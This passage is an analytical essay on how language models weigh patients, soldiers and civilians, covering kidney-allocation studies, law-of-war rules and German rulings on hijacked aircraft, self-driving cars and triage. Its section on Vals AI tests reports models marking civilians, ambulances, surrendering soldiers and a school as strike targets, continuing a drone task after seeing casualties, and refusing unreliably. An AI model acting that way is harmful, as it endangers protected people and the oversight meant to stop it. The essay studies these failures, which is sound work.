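An earlier study by some of the same researchers found nearly the opposite. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, number of dependent children and daily drinks before diagnosis. In one version of the test, the models could flip a coin, but they did so rarely and much less often than people.

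*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* attributes the difference to how the patients differed. In the earlier study, a model could choose the younger patient or the one with more children, but in the later one the patients differed only in the habit, and most models wouldn't decide on that basis. The wording of the random option doesn't explain much, since five of the newer models chose it 73.5 per cent of the time when the researchers renamed it "flip a coin", compared with 79.3 per cent when it was called "decide randomly".

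But most of the models did choose on the basis of a habit when nothing else separated the patients. Three of the earlier pairs differed only in drinking. In two of these, one patient didn't drink and the other had one or two drinks a day. When the models had to pick a patient, eight of the nine chose the non-drinker at least 98 per cent of the time. The published figures show the ninth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, favouring the drinker in one of the two pairs.

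A likely reason is that Dickerson and colleagues told the models that transplants almost always succeed, but not that the drinker would live as long afterwards. A model that expected drinkers to do worse could choose the non-drinker without blaming the drinker. The later study's hip replacement cases, in which smoking hadn't caused the patient's arthritis but could slow healing and lead to infection, support this explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning chose the non-smoker in 85 per cent of those trials, but chose at random in every kidney and lung cancer trial. Most other models changed little, so the average rate of choosing the non-smoker was only 23 per cent for hip replacements, up from 16 per cent for kidneys.

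The two studies also had only one model in common, Llama 3.3 70B, and developers may have trained newer models to be more careful about such choices. Running the newer models on the drinking pairs, with and without the sentence about prognosis, would show how much each difference matters.

Some of the older models gave drinking a lot of weight. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash would give a kidney to a 70-year-old who drank once a month and had skin cancer in remission, rather than to a healthy 30-year-old who had five drinks a day. People usually put age first. Five drinks a day is a serious medical risk, but prognosis alone seems unlikely to justify the models' choice.

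The same study is one of the few to include a criminal record in a medical choice. Some patients had committed serious crimes, and models often didn't trade these off against how many children a patient had or how much the patient drank, even where people would. Presumably they kept choosing the patient with fewer crimes. UNOS's ethics committee advises against counting a conviction, so a transplant centre that relied on such a model could go against that advice. The models might have been predicting future crimes, since the prompt didn't rule that out. They also had no option to choose at random in these cases.

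### Equal treatment, habit or an extra option

The newer models' random choices have at least three possible explanations. The models may apply a principle of equal treatment, under which past conduct doesn't weaken anyone's claim to a kidney. They may have learned in training to avoid any answer that looks discriminatory. Or they may slightly prefer A and use the random option to avoid saying so. These explanations predict different results if a researcher changes the kidney case.

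| Change to the kidney case | Equal treatment | Learned avoidance | Slight preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the random option | Each patient about half the time | Frequent refusals | A nearly every time |
| Offer "decline to choose" instead | Much less popular, since it gives nobody an equal chance | About as popular | About as popular |
| Let B gain somewhat more from the kidney | B, if the model also counts benefits | Still random | B |

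Nobody seems to have published a version of the first test that uses the newer models and gives patients equal prognoses. The older models' choices against drinkers could reflect either a slight preference or a prediction that drinkers would do worse. GPT-4o did something similar with nationalities, choosing "No preference" when that was an option and ranking countries when it wasn't.

The extra option can't be the only cause, though. The older models could choose a coin flip but mostly didn't, and two-thirds of people chose A although they too could have left it to chance. When the newer models were asked the kidney question alone in a new conversation, random choices fell from 83 to 64 per cent, and choices of both A and B rose. If the random option had only been masking a preference for A, there would be no reason for choices of B to rise.

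The researchers ran the second test on five models. The models chose "decline to choose" 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 79.3 per cent for "decide randomly". The drop suggests that some models favoured giving the patients an equal chance, but a majority of choices were still for the third option, as learned avoidance would predict. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it in every trial under either wording.

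Models readily chose between patients of different ages, so a general aversion to ranking patients doesn't fit the evidence. An aversion to ranking them by blame fits better, though it isn't absolute. The models chose A three times as often when B had known the risk as when B had no easy way of knowing it. In the minority of cases where they chose A, they seem to have counted culpability against B much as people do.

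Other evidence suggests that models give equality a lot of weight in medical questions. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) made 11 models choose between four standard principles of medical ethics. All of them put justice first, usually taking it to mean equal distribution and less often giving more to those in greater need. A model that applied equal distribution everywhere could choose at random between a dying patient and one who could safely wait, which few triage rules would allow.

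Equal treatment and learned avoidance can overlap as explanations for why a model leaves a choice to chance, because a model that has a principle must have learned it somewhere. Training can change how often a model does this. Dickerson and colleagues took four small models that never flipped a coin and trained them on 3,960 decisions by people. Afterwards the models flipped it fairly often, but more than 60 per cent of those flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, so the models had not learned when people are undecided.

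Newer models probably treat two patients equally when they differ only in a past habit. This may not hold for other kinds of conduct. Older models' answers about crime suggest that an offender might fare worse than a smoker, and nobody has repeated those cases on newer models with an option to choose at random and patients whose prospects are equal.

### Surgeons, nurses and one sleeping bag

A patient's job raises different questions from their habits, because a surgeon or nurse who recovers may be able to save others. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (Lee, 2026) tests how job titles affect models' choices after a disaster. In the scenario, Alex has a stiff hand, Riley has a ringing ear, and there is one sleeping bag left. Six models each answered every version of the scenario 200 times. The table gives the number of times they chose Alex.

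| Model | No jobs given | Alex a head nurse, Riley a student nurse | Alex a surgeon, Riley a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 161 | 180 | 197 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Grok 4.5 | 38 | 200 | 193 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 198 | 200 | 33 |
| Qwen3 235B | 37 | 85 | 87 |

Job titles changed some models' choices. Grok 4.5 went from usually choosing Riley to always choosing Alex once Alex was the head nurse. Llama 3.3 70B chose the head nurse over the student every time but usually chose the nurse over the surgeon. If it simply favoured the more senior person, it would have chosen the surgeon too.

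Lee suggests that Llama treated a surgeon with a stiff hand as less useful than a nurse with a ringing ear, who could still help the injured. That would be a judgment about instrumental value, but another model could reason that a surgeon's hands are worth protecting and reach the opposite answer. The experiment can't distinguish these judgments from deference to rank, because Alex always has both the hand injury and the senior job. Swapping the jobs but not the injuries would separate them. Gemini and GPT already chose Alex every time when no titles were given, so their results can't show whether seniority helped him.

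For Claude Sonnet 5, job titles mainly affected whether it chose anyone. It declined to choose in 39 runs without titles but in only two when Alex and Riley were nurses, and the 37 extra choices were split almost evenly between them. The choice was also about who got a sleeping bag, not medical treatment. Lee asked the models whom to treat first only without job titles, so the study shows that a title can change who gets help, but not how it would affect triage.

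Job titles also affected whom the models blamed. In another of Lee's cases, two people have the same eye injury and each says the other caused it. Without job titles, all six models treated them equally in every run. When one was described as a surgeon and the other as a painter, Grok blamed the painter in 193 of 200 runs, Qwen in 171 and Gemini in 146, while the other three almost always stayed neutral. Lee thinks the models associated the painter with a swinging brush and the surgeon with a steady hand, but neither association is evidence about what happened. If a system gave lower priority to whoever was at fault, a guess like this could move the painter down the queue even if the system gave no job special value.

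Being a parent is a social role too, and models treated it inconsistently. In Dickerson and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models gave a kidney to the patient with more dependent children when nothing else differed. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the one with fewer. Changing the order of the questions or the patients could reverse a model's choice, and these reversals almost always occurred in pairs where the number of dependents differed.

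*Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) uses a format that is better than a forced choice for testing the effect of roles. Each model gives the probability that each of two patients should get the last treatment slot, then gives the probabilities again after being told that one is a primary caregiver and the other has no dependents. A move from 50 to 55 per cent would show that any preference for caregivers was slight. The same format would work for a surgeon and a nurse with identical injuries, with the choice being about treatment instead of a sleeping bag.

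## How are soldiers weighed against civilians, and do models keep the distinction?

In the law of war, a person's protection depends mainly on their function in the fighting and very little on moral guilt, and it can change within seconds. An army can lawfully kill an enemy soldier in his sleep, but if he is wounded an hour later, its surgeon may have to treat him before a comrade.

### Who may be attacked

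The basic rule, distinction, requires armies to tell soldiers from civilians and to aim only at soldiers and military objects. Additional Protocol I of 1977 sets out this rule, which also binds states outside the treaty as customary law. The table shows how the rule applies to eight people.

| Person | May the enemy attack them? |
|---|---|
| Conscript asleep in barracks | Yes |
| Army medic with only medical duties | No, unless the medic commits acts harmful to the enemy |
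| Soldier with raised hands | No, because he is hors de combat |
| Pilot parachuting from a burning aircraft | No, not during the descent |
| Paratrooper dropping in to fight | Yes |
| Civilian driving ammunition to a gun crew | Yes, during the delivery |
| Civilian working in an ammunition factory | No, although the factory is usually a lawful target |
| Civilian propagandist | No |

Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed three conditions for direct participation. First, the act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or damage protected objects. Second, the harm must follow directly from the act. Third, the act must be meant to help one side against the other. The driver meets all three conditions. The factory worker fails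 the second, because other people have to carry and fire the shells before they hurt anyone. In the ICRC's view, fighters who belong to an organised armed group can be attacked for as long as they keep that role, even between battles.

Under the law, a conscript can be attacked even if he hates the war and has never fired a shot, while a propagandist who has spent years calling for the war is protected from attack. A rule based on culpability would do the reverse. In April 1999 NATO bombed the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade and killed 16 people. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought that propaganda alone might not have made the station a lawful target, but that its possible role in military communications could. If a propagandist has committed a crime, a court can punish him afterwards.

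### One strike in numbers

The rule of distinction limits what an army may aim at, and the rule of proportionality limits the harm it may do to civilians nearby. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and their property is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Harm to enemy soldiers who are still lawful targets isn't counted in this comparison.

Suppose an army wants to bomb an ammunition depot. Thirty conscripts guard it day and night, and the bomb would kill them all. A workshop next door has 16 people in it by day and 4 at night, and the bomb would give each of them a 50 per cent chance of dying. If the depot survives, its shells will kill about 15 of the attacking army's soldiers.

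| | Strike by day | Strike at night |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers killed | 30 | 30 |
| Civilians killed | 8 | 2 |
| Attacker's soldiers saved | 15 | 15 |
| Net lives saved, counting everyone equally | −23 | −17 |
| Deaths that count under proportionality | 8 | 2 |

Someone who counted every life equally and considered only these deaths would not strike the depot. Under the law, the commander weighs two civilian deaths against the advantage of destroying the depot, and most commanders would probably not consider those deaths excessive. A separate duty of precaution rules out the daytime strike if waiting until dark is feasible and gives a similar advantage.

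The civilian toll may also include people far from the explosion. Armies have to anticipate foreseeable indirect harm, including harm from damaged infrastructure (Geairon, 2026). If the bomb would also cut the power to a clinic and three patients would probably die, the night strike's civilian toll would be five.

No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths are excessive. Some armies set numerical thresholds, but these mostly determine who has to approve a strike, and a strike below the threshold can still be unlawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, urban strikes with an expected toll of 35 civilians needed approval from as high as the US Secretary of Defense.

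It is tempting to describe all this as a welfare weight of zero for enemy soldiers. But if the thirty guards walk out with their hands up, the attackers may no longer aim at them at all. A soldier's life is worth the same to him before and after he raises his hands, so what has changed is his protection. (Lawyers disagree about wounded soldiers and medics who happen to be near a target. The ICRC includes them in the proportionality count, while the US Defense Department's manual has left them out.)

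### Are soldiers on both sides morally equal?

The guards at the depot have the same legal status whether their country started the war or is defending itself. Michael Walzer defended this on moral grounds in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), calling it the moral equality of soldiers. He argued that soldiers rarely decide whether to go to war, and that most fight out of loyalty or because the state makes them. In his view, once they take up arms they are dangerous to each other, and each side loses its right not to be attacked by the other.

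McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) rejects the view that soldiers are liable to attack simply because they are dangerous. A bank robber doesn't gain a right to shoot the guard just because the guard has drawn a gun. If being dangerous doesn't make the guard liable, it can't make a soldier liable when he is defending his country against invasion. McMahan therefore applies his general theory of liability to soldiers, which holds that people become liable by being responsible for an unjust threat. Under this theory, invading soldiers are usually liable and defending soldiers usually aren't.

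This makes the depot case depend on which side is the aggressor. If the attacking army is the aggressor, the thirty guards have done nothing to lose their rights, and their deaths count against the strike as heavily as the deaths in the workshop. Destroying the depot also brings no legitimate advantage to weigh against those deaths, since it only helps an unjust invasion. If the attacking army is fighting in defense, the guards are liable, though a frightened conscript may be liable to less harm than a volunteer who knew the war was wrong.

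Walzer's defenders often point out that soldiers know little about the war they are fighting. A nineteen-year-old conscript has heard only his government's account and may face prison if he refuses to fight. McMahan accepts that this can excuse him. The excuse reduces his blame, but it doesn't make the killing permissible or take away any rights from the people he attacks. McMahan adds that soldiers should be more sceptical than they are, since at most one side in a war can usually be in the right.

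Seth Lazar's objection is harder to answer. If even slight responsibility for an unjust war makes a person liable to be killed, then many civilians are liable too, because they paid taxes, voted for the government or cheered the troops. That threatens to remove the protection of civilians. If liability instead requires a good deal of responsibility, then many conscripts aren't liable, and even a defending army isn't permitted to kill them. Almost any war would then be impossible to fight justly.

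McMahan replies that a typical voter contributes far too little to be liable to death, and that killing voters rarely stops an army. He accepts that some civilians could be liable in principle, such as the United Fruit Company executives who helped persuade the US government to organise the overthrow of Guatemala's government in 1954. His position is consistent, but it gives up the simple rule that protects civilians, and an army that believed it could identify the guilty ones would probably count far too many as guilty.

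Partly for this reason, McMahan doesn't want the law to follow his moral theory, at least for now. No impartial court can rule on whether a war is just while it is being fought, and each side would claim the extra rights meant for the just side. Walzer thinks this concedes too much. In his view, McMahan has described what individual responsibility would be like if war resembled peacetime, but soldiers need a morality for the conditions they are actually in.

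McMahan's argument that an invader wrongs the defender he kills seems the stronger one. The case for holding both sides to the same rules in practice is just as strong, and both men accept such rules. A targeting program that applied McMahan's moral theory directly would need a judgment about whose war was just, and the army that owned the program would already have made that judgment.

### Must soldiers take risks for civilians on the other side?

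Suppose the commander could instead destroy the depot with a night raid on foot. The raid would kill as many guards as the bomb and no one in the workshop, but one of the raiders would probably die. If everyone's life counts equally, the raid is better, because one person besides the guards would die instead of two.

In 2005 Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, published a set of principles for fighting terrorism that would point the other way. They ranked the people whom an army should try to protect:

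1. The state's own civilians
2. Other people not involved in terrorism, in places the state effectively controls
3. The state's own soldiers
4. Other people not involved in terrorism, in places the state doesn't control
5. People indirectly involved in terrorism
6. People directly involved in terrorism

If the depot and workshop belong to a terrorist group across the border, the people in the workshop are in the fourth group and the raiders are in the third. Kasher and Yadlin argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that his state needs a compelling reason to risk his life. They hold that terrorists who operate among civilians are responsible for endangering those civilians. Their ranking doesn't set how many civilians would outweigh one soldier, and they keep proportionality as a separate limit. But a commander who was adding up lives would prefer the bomb here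 only if he gave a raider more than twice the weight of a person in the workshop.

Avishai Margalit and Walzer answered them in the *New York Review of Books* in 2009. They imagined that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had seized Manara, a kibbutz in northern Israel, and was sheltering among civilians there. The civilians might be Israelis, foreign volunteers who supported Israel, foreign protesters who opposed it, or villagers whom Hezbollah had brought from Lebanon. Margalit and Walzer argued that the army should take the same care and accept the same risks in all four cases.

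They think soldiers who fight among civilians have to accept some of the danger they bring with them, but not because a soldier's life is worth less. Walzer's book gives an example from the First World War, in which British soldiers clearing cellars shouted a warning before throwing in their grenades. The warning gave any Germans below a chance to shoot first, but it also saved a family hiding in one of the cellars.

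The Manara example is a weaker objection to Kasher and Yadlin than it seems. If a kibbutz that Hezbollah has just seized still counts as a place Israel controls, all four groups of civilians rank above the soldiers on their list, and the two sides could agree about Manara. They would still disagree about the same villagers at home in Lebanon. Control is a better reason than nationality for treating people differently, because a state that governs a place has taken on duties to everyone in it. But a villager has as much to lose on either side of the border, and the same army endangers her in both places.

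Margalit and Walzer's position seems stronger for that reason, though it leaves open how much risk is enough. They say the commander should ask whether he would send the raid if the two people likely to die in the workshop were his own citizens. The duty of precaution doesn't settle this either, because it requires whatever is "feasible", and lawyers disagree about how far danger to soldiers makes a precaution unfeasible.

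### What Vals AI found

In November 2026 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested whether language models would help to find targets. Its paper *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports three exercises with 14 models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

In one exercise, the researchers built a virtual battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They placed almost 200 cameras in it to imitate drone views and asked the models to mark military targets in the images. Models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. The principle of distinction and the protection of people hors de combat are meant to prevent these mistakes.

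The percentages that news reports quote for this exercise measure how willing each model was to do the task, and can't show which was better at sparing civilians. According to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 per cent of its responses and GPT-6 Astra in 6 per cent, but those targets include tanks and armed soldiers. If one model marked something in 6 per cent of images and included a civilian every time, while another marked something in 71 per cent and included a civilian in a tenth of those, they would mark civilians in 6 and 7 per cent of all images. The rates are similar, although the second model distinguishes civilians from soldiers far better.

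The satellite exercise gives a rate for one protected site, an elementary school beside a military complex in Minab, Iran. An American strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. The exercise used real images of the site from 2024 and 2025. By then a fence had separated the school from the complex for several years, and the more detailed images showed children in a playground, as Antipov (2026) describes in *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов*, a Russian-language account of the tests.

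Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of 32 standard trials (69 per cent), while three OpenAI models never did, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, marked it in 6 per cent, Antipov reports. Chance can't explain so large a gap. But all the trials used the same school, so they don't give a general error rate for schools near military bases.

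A low rate may also mean that a model did less of the task. NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 marked any target in only 6 per cent of satellite trials, against 92 per cent for Opus 5.5. A model that marks no targets cannot mark a school, so part of the difference between older and newer Claude models is probably in their willingness to do the task. Even so, when Opus 5.5 did the task, it did not leave out the school.

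In the third exercise, a model looked at images from a surveillance drone and reported whether it could see people. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the model then saw the dead and wounded. Most models continued the task. In one run, Antipov writes, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped only after eight strikes, whose victims included children, people in press or aid workers' vests, and a surrendering soldier. In a run that Vals AI displays, GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations and saw the aftermath of 20 strikes.

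Across the three exercises, models seldom refused, and their refusals were not robust. Vals AI did not evaluate how accurately the models identified targets, whether they complied with the law of war, or how they would perform in a deployed weapon or a real US military workflow. It also didn't ask the models to decide on strikes, which models typically refuse to do. It tested commercial models, and 24 Канал's *Это доступно каждому* (2026) notes that companies may supply different ones to armed forces. Anthropic said the examples broke its rules and that it was developing further safeguards. OpenAI said it was working on similar measures for drones.

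Models wouldn't order a strike, but this is only mildly reassuring. Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that the companies' promises about fully autonomous weapons draw attention away from tools that help people select and check targets. An officer short of time may approve a target list that includes a school.

### Perception, law or moral weight

A model that marks a surrendering soldier as a target may have failed to detect his raised hands. It may also have detected them but lacked the information that surrender protects him, or had that information and given his protection too little weight. A better camera could fix the first error but not the last.

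The drone images can't distinguish between these explanations, because small figures in poor footage are hard to identify. The surveillance exercise is more informative, because the model did notice the casualties. Shown the aftermath of a strike, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that "this looks like a scene with casualties — that's fine, just report". It may not have understood that its own reports were leading to the casualties, but it didn't check whether they were.

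Text-based studies don't depend on a model's ability to interpret images. In Drinkall's simulations, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played six imaginary nations in a crisis over 14 turns. Each nation could choose up to three actions a turn from a list of 30 that plainly named targets such as "Refugee Camp" and "Civilian Hospital". Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model.

| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes |
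|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 |

The option was labelled "Civilian Hospital", so the models did not mistake these targets for military ones. The 3.47 strikes were about 1.4 per cent of the 252 actions that six nations could take, with three actions each on 14 turns. Half of the options were military strikes, which Drinkall thinks may have encouraged aggression. The models were also playing rival states, so a model could choose a strike because it thought a ruthless government would, even if it didn't think the strike was right.

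Drinkall also scored the expected civilian deaths from each strike on a civilian target or one also used by the military, such as a railway station. Strikes on airbases and warships got no score, so the measure leaves out soldiers, as proportionality does. The average score rose from 16.5 expected deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A model that respects the limits early in a crisis may therefore not respect them later.

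Ignorance of the law doesn't explain GPT-4o's results very well. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models requests that openly broke the law of war, and most models refused them. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), GPT-4o was one of the models that refused more than 98 per cent of the 322 requests. Yet it chose a civilian target in about a third of the simulations. It seems to have recognised the rule when a request openly broke it, but missed or disregarded it when managing a crisis.

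In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure separately whether models recognize legal constraints and whether they comply with them. They wrote 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked nine models for a plan. Experts in military law wrote checklists for scoring the answers. The table gives the share of legal constraints that each model mentioned and the share of its decisions that complied with the law.

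| Model | Constraints mentioned | Decisions that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.4% | 31.0% |

Models that mentioned more constraints also complied more often. Li and colleagues conclude that violations come mainly from failing to notice that a rule applies, and seldom from noticing it and breaking it anyway. That is plausible for the three small models, which often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. But a correlation across nine models is weak evidence, because larger models are better at most things and would probably notice more rules and break fewer even if one did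 not cause the other. A more direct test would count how often each model broke a rule it had just mentioned.

The kinds of violation also suggest that failures of recognition don't explain all of them. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of violations, attacks on protected sites 27 per cent, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 per cent. A planner can know that proportionality applies and still accept too many civilian deaths. Li and colleagues report that the leading commercial models' mistakes were often of this sort, in cases with several competing aims. For those models, the remaining problem may be weighting.

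Three of the nine models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also scored all the answers, including their own, by majority vote using the experts' checklists. The gaps between the top few models therefore deserve some caution, but the gap between large and small models is too wide to be explained by this overlap. That gap matters for drones, which can carry only small computers. When the researchers compressed Llama 3.2 3B to save memory, its compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent.

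Refusals were a poor guide to compliance with the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more scenarios than Claude Opus 4.6 (10.3 against 8.1 per cent) but broke the law more often in those it answered. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, and no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence in the two groups was similar.

None of these studies measures how much weight a model gives a soldier's life. A model that weighs soldiers and civilians equally could still follow the law perfectly if it treats distinction as a rule about whom an army may attack, and a model might mark a medic by mistake even if it gives soldiers' lives almost no weight. To find out why a model marks a protected person, researchers could ask it three questions about the same image, each in a separate conversation: what the person is doing, whether the law protects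 someone doing that, and which targets it would mark.

| What the model sees | What it says about the law | What it marks | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier aiming a rifle | Surrendering soldiers are protected | The surrendering soldier | Perception |
| A soldier with raised hands | He may be attacked | The surrendering soldier | Knowledge of the law |
| A soldier with raised hands | He is protected | The surrendering soldier | Weighting, or failure to apply the rule |

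Adding a reminder of the rule to the marking task would help separate two explanations for the last row. With the reminder, a model that had only failed to apply the rule should leave the soldier out, while one that gave his protection too little weight might still mark him.

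## When does the law let role or conduct change a person's protection?

The law gives a state much less freedom to decide who dies in peacetime than in war. German judges and lawmakers have set out the limits in unusual detail for hijacked aircraft, self-driving cars and intensive-care beds. Their rules mostly forbid weighing one person against another. But other laws punish people more for killing a police officer, or refuse compensation to victims with a criminal record.

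### Hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a phone call to the United States. The authorities met his demands and he landed. Two years later, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft, as a last resort, if someone was going to use it to kill people.

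The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The court held that every human life is equally valuable, regardless of a person's condition or how long they have left to live. It concluded that the state may not kill innocent passengers and crew to save people on the ground, because that would treat those on board as mere objects in an operation to rescue others.

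The court treats the equal value of lives as a limit on what the state may do to people who had no part in creating the danger, however many others could be saved. Suppose a plane with a hundred passengers is heading for a stadium, where it will kill a thousand spectators, and the passengers will die within minutes whatever anyone does. Someone who added up lives with equal weights would shoot the plane down, but the court's rule forbids it.

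The court dismissed as a fiction the argument that passengers accept the risk of being shot down when they board. It also rejected the argument that they are doomed anyway, because the constitution protects a life regardless of how long it will last, and because people on the ground usually couldn't be sure that the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had told the judges that even a fighter pilot flying nearby can learn little about what is happening on board. The court left open whether people might have a duty to sacrifice themselves when an attack threatens to destroy the state, since this law wasn't about such attacks.

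The uncertainty is a good reason for caution in most real hijackings. But when the facts are clear, dignity is the only justification left for the ban, and in the stadium case a thousand people would die so that a hundred others could live a few minutes longer.

The judges ruled, however, that shooting down a plane with only attackers on board would respect the attackers' dignity, because it would hold them accountable for events they had set in motion and could stop at any time. Doubts about their intentions also count against them, since they can easily show that they are harmless by turning away or landing. It is harder for a wounded man whom the police have mistaken for a terrorist to show that he is harmless.

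This reasoning is about liability, not desert. It allows force only against people responsible for a present threat, and only when the force is necessary and proportionate. The Federal Constitutional Court said that the attackers' conduct lowers the weight of the interference with their right to life, but this applies only to the force needed to stop the attack. If the attackers landed and surrendered, the ruling would give the state no reason to let wounded attackers die.

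The court struck down even this part of the law, but for a separate reason. The federal government had no power to pass it, because the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief.

### Self-driving cars

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the German transport minister had appointed, applied similar principles to cars. Its chair, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the constitutional court. Rule 9 of its report covers accidents that a car can't avoid, and has four parts:

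1. Software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
2. It must not offset victims against one another.
3. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
4. People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't involved.

The second and third parts seem to conflict, since a car that hits one person to avoid three seems to offset victims against each other. The commission answers that nobody knows who will be in the smaller group when engineers write the software, so a rule that minimises injuries can be in everyone's interest. It compares such a rule to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers the risk each person faces before anyone knows who will be harmed.

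The commission recognises that this works only if the rule lowers everyone's risk equally. Suppose self-driving cars face ten dilemmas a year between killing one person and killing three. Deciding by coin toss would kill about 20 people a year, and always hitting the smaller group would kill 10. If everyone is equally likely to be in either group, everyone's risk halves. But if the lone person is always a cyclist and the three are always in another car, cyclist deaths rise from 5 a year to 10 while the other deaths fall from 15 to none, so cyclists would have a good reason to reject the rule.

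The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them. It also acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers dispute the aircraft ruling it was building on.

#### Who is involved in the risk?

The fourth part lets people's conduct affect who bears the harm. A car may not protect its passenger by swerving into someone on the pavement, because the passenger's journey helped to create the danger. A passenger can be involved in this sense without being at fault, and may even have been asleep in the back of a robot taxi. The passenger is much more like McMahan's careful driver than the drunk driver.

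The rule doesn't settle who else counts as involved. A pedestrian who crosses on a red signal has helped to create a risk, but one waiting at the kerb for the signal to change has not. A baby in the back seat didn't choose to be there, so she counts as involved if that means being part of the traffic, but not if it means choosing to take part.

The commission also says that passengers have no duty to sacrifice themselves for others. It describes a car on a hillside road that must either go over a cliff or drive towards children playing in the road, though it uses the case to ask whether a programmer may make such a decision at all. If the children count as uninvolved, Rule 9 seems to require the car to go over the cliff. But if the passenger has no duty to die for them, it is hard to see why the software should be programmed to sacrifice him.

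#### What the statute adopted

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, StVG) has had rules for vehicles that operate without a human driver in approved areas. Their accident-avoidance systems must be designed to prevent and reduce harm, and must give human life the highest priority. If danger to one life or another is unavoidable, the system may not weight people further by personal characteristics ("anhand persönlicher Merkmale").

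This ban is broader than the first part of Rule 9 because it isn't tied to examples such as age or gender. A criminal record or a job as a police officer would presumably count as a personal characteristic, so a car would not be allowed to use either, even if it could detect them.

The Act leaves out the fourth part of Rule 9. Crossing on red is conduct and probably not a personal characteristic, so the Act's wording may allow a car to favour a pedestrian who waited. A manufacturer that wanted to be legally safe would ignore who crossed on red when deciding whom to protect. Several of the language models that bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested strongly favoured lawful pedestrians. These models weren't driving cars, but a company that built a model's preferences into a car would first have to determine whether the Act allows that preference.

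One objection to any such programming is that people could take permission for algorithms to make life-and-death decisions as approval of the idea that lives have unequal worth (von Ungern-Sternberg 2020, *Tod durch Algorithmus?*). This is a serious objection to ranking people by age or occupation, but a weaker one to a rule that puts the safety of a person on the pavement ahead of the passenger's, because the passenger would get the same priority if the two swapped places.

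The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles across the EU, and Germany now accepts that approval in place of its own operating permit. The regulation's technical annex also forbids weighting by personal characteristics and forbids ranking the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of people inside. The second ban is close to the fourth part of Rule 9, but it doesn't require the car to favour the people outside.

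### Intensive-care beds

During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine people with disabilities or serious illnesses complained to the constitutional court that no law protected them if hospitals ran out of intensive-care beds. The court ruled in favour of eight of them in December 2021, in *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations*. It relied on a sentence in Article 3(3) of the constitution that forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. The court held that this sentence obliges parliament to act when lives are at stake and people can't protect themselves, and that parliament had done nothing.

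The court left the triage rule to parliament but said which kind of prognosis doctors may use. They may consider a patient's chance of surviving the present illness, because that doesn't involve judging what a life is worth. The court said they may not consider how long the patient would live afterwards, because many disabled people would then regularly miss out on treatment.

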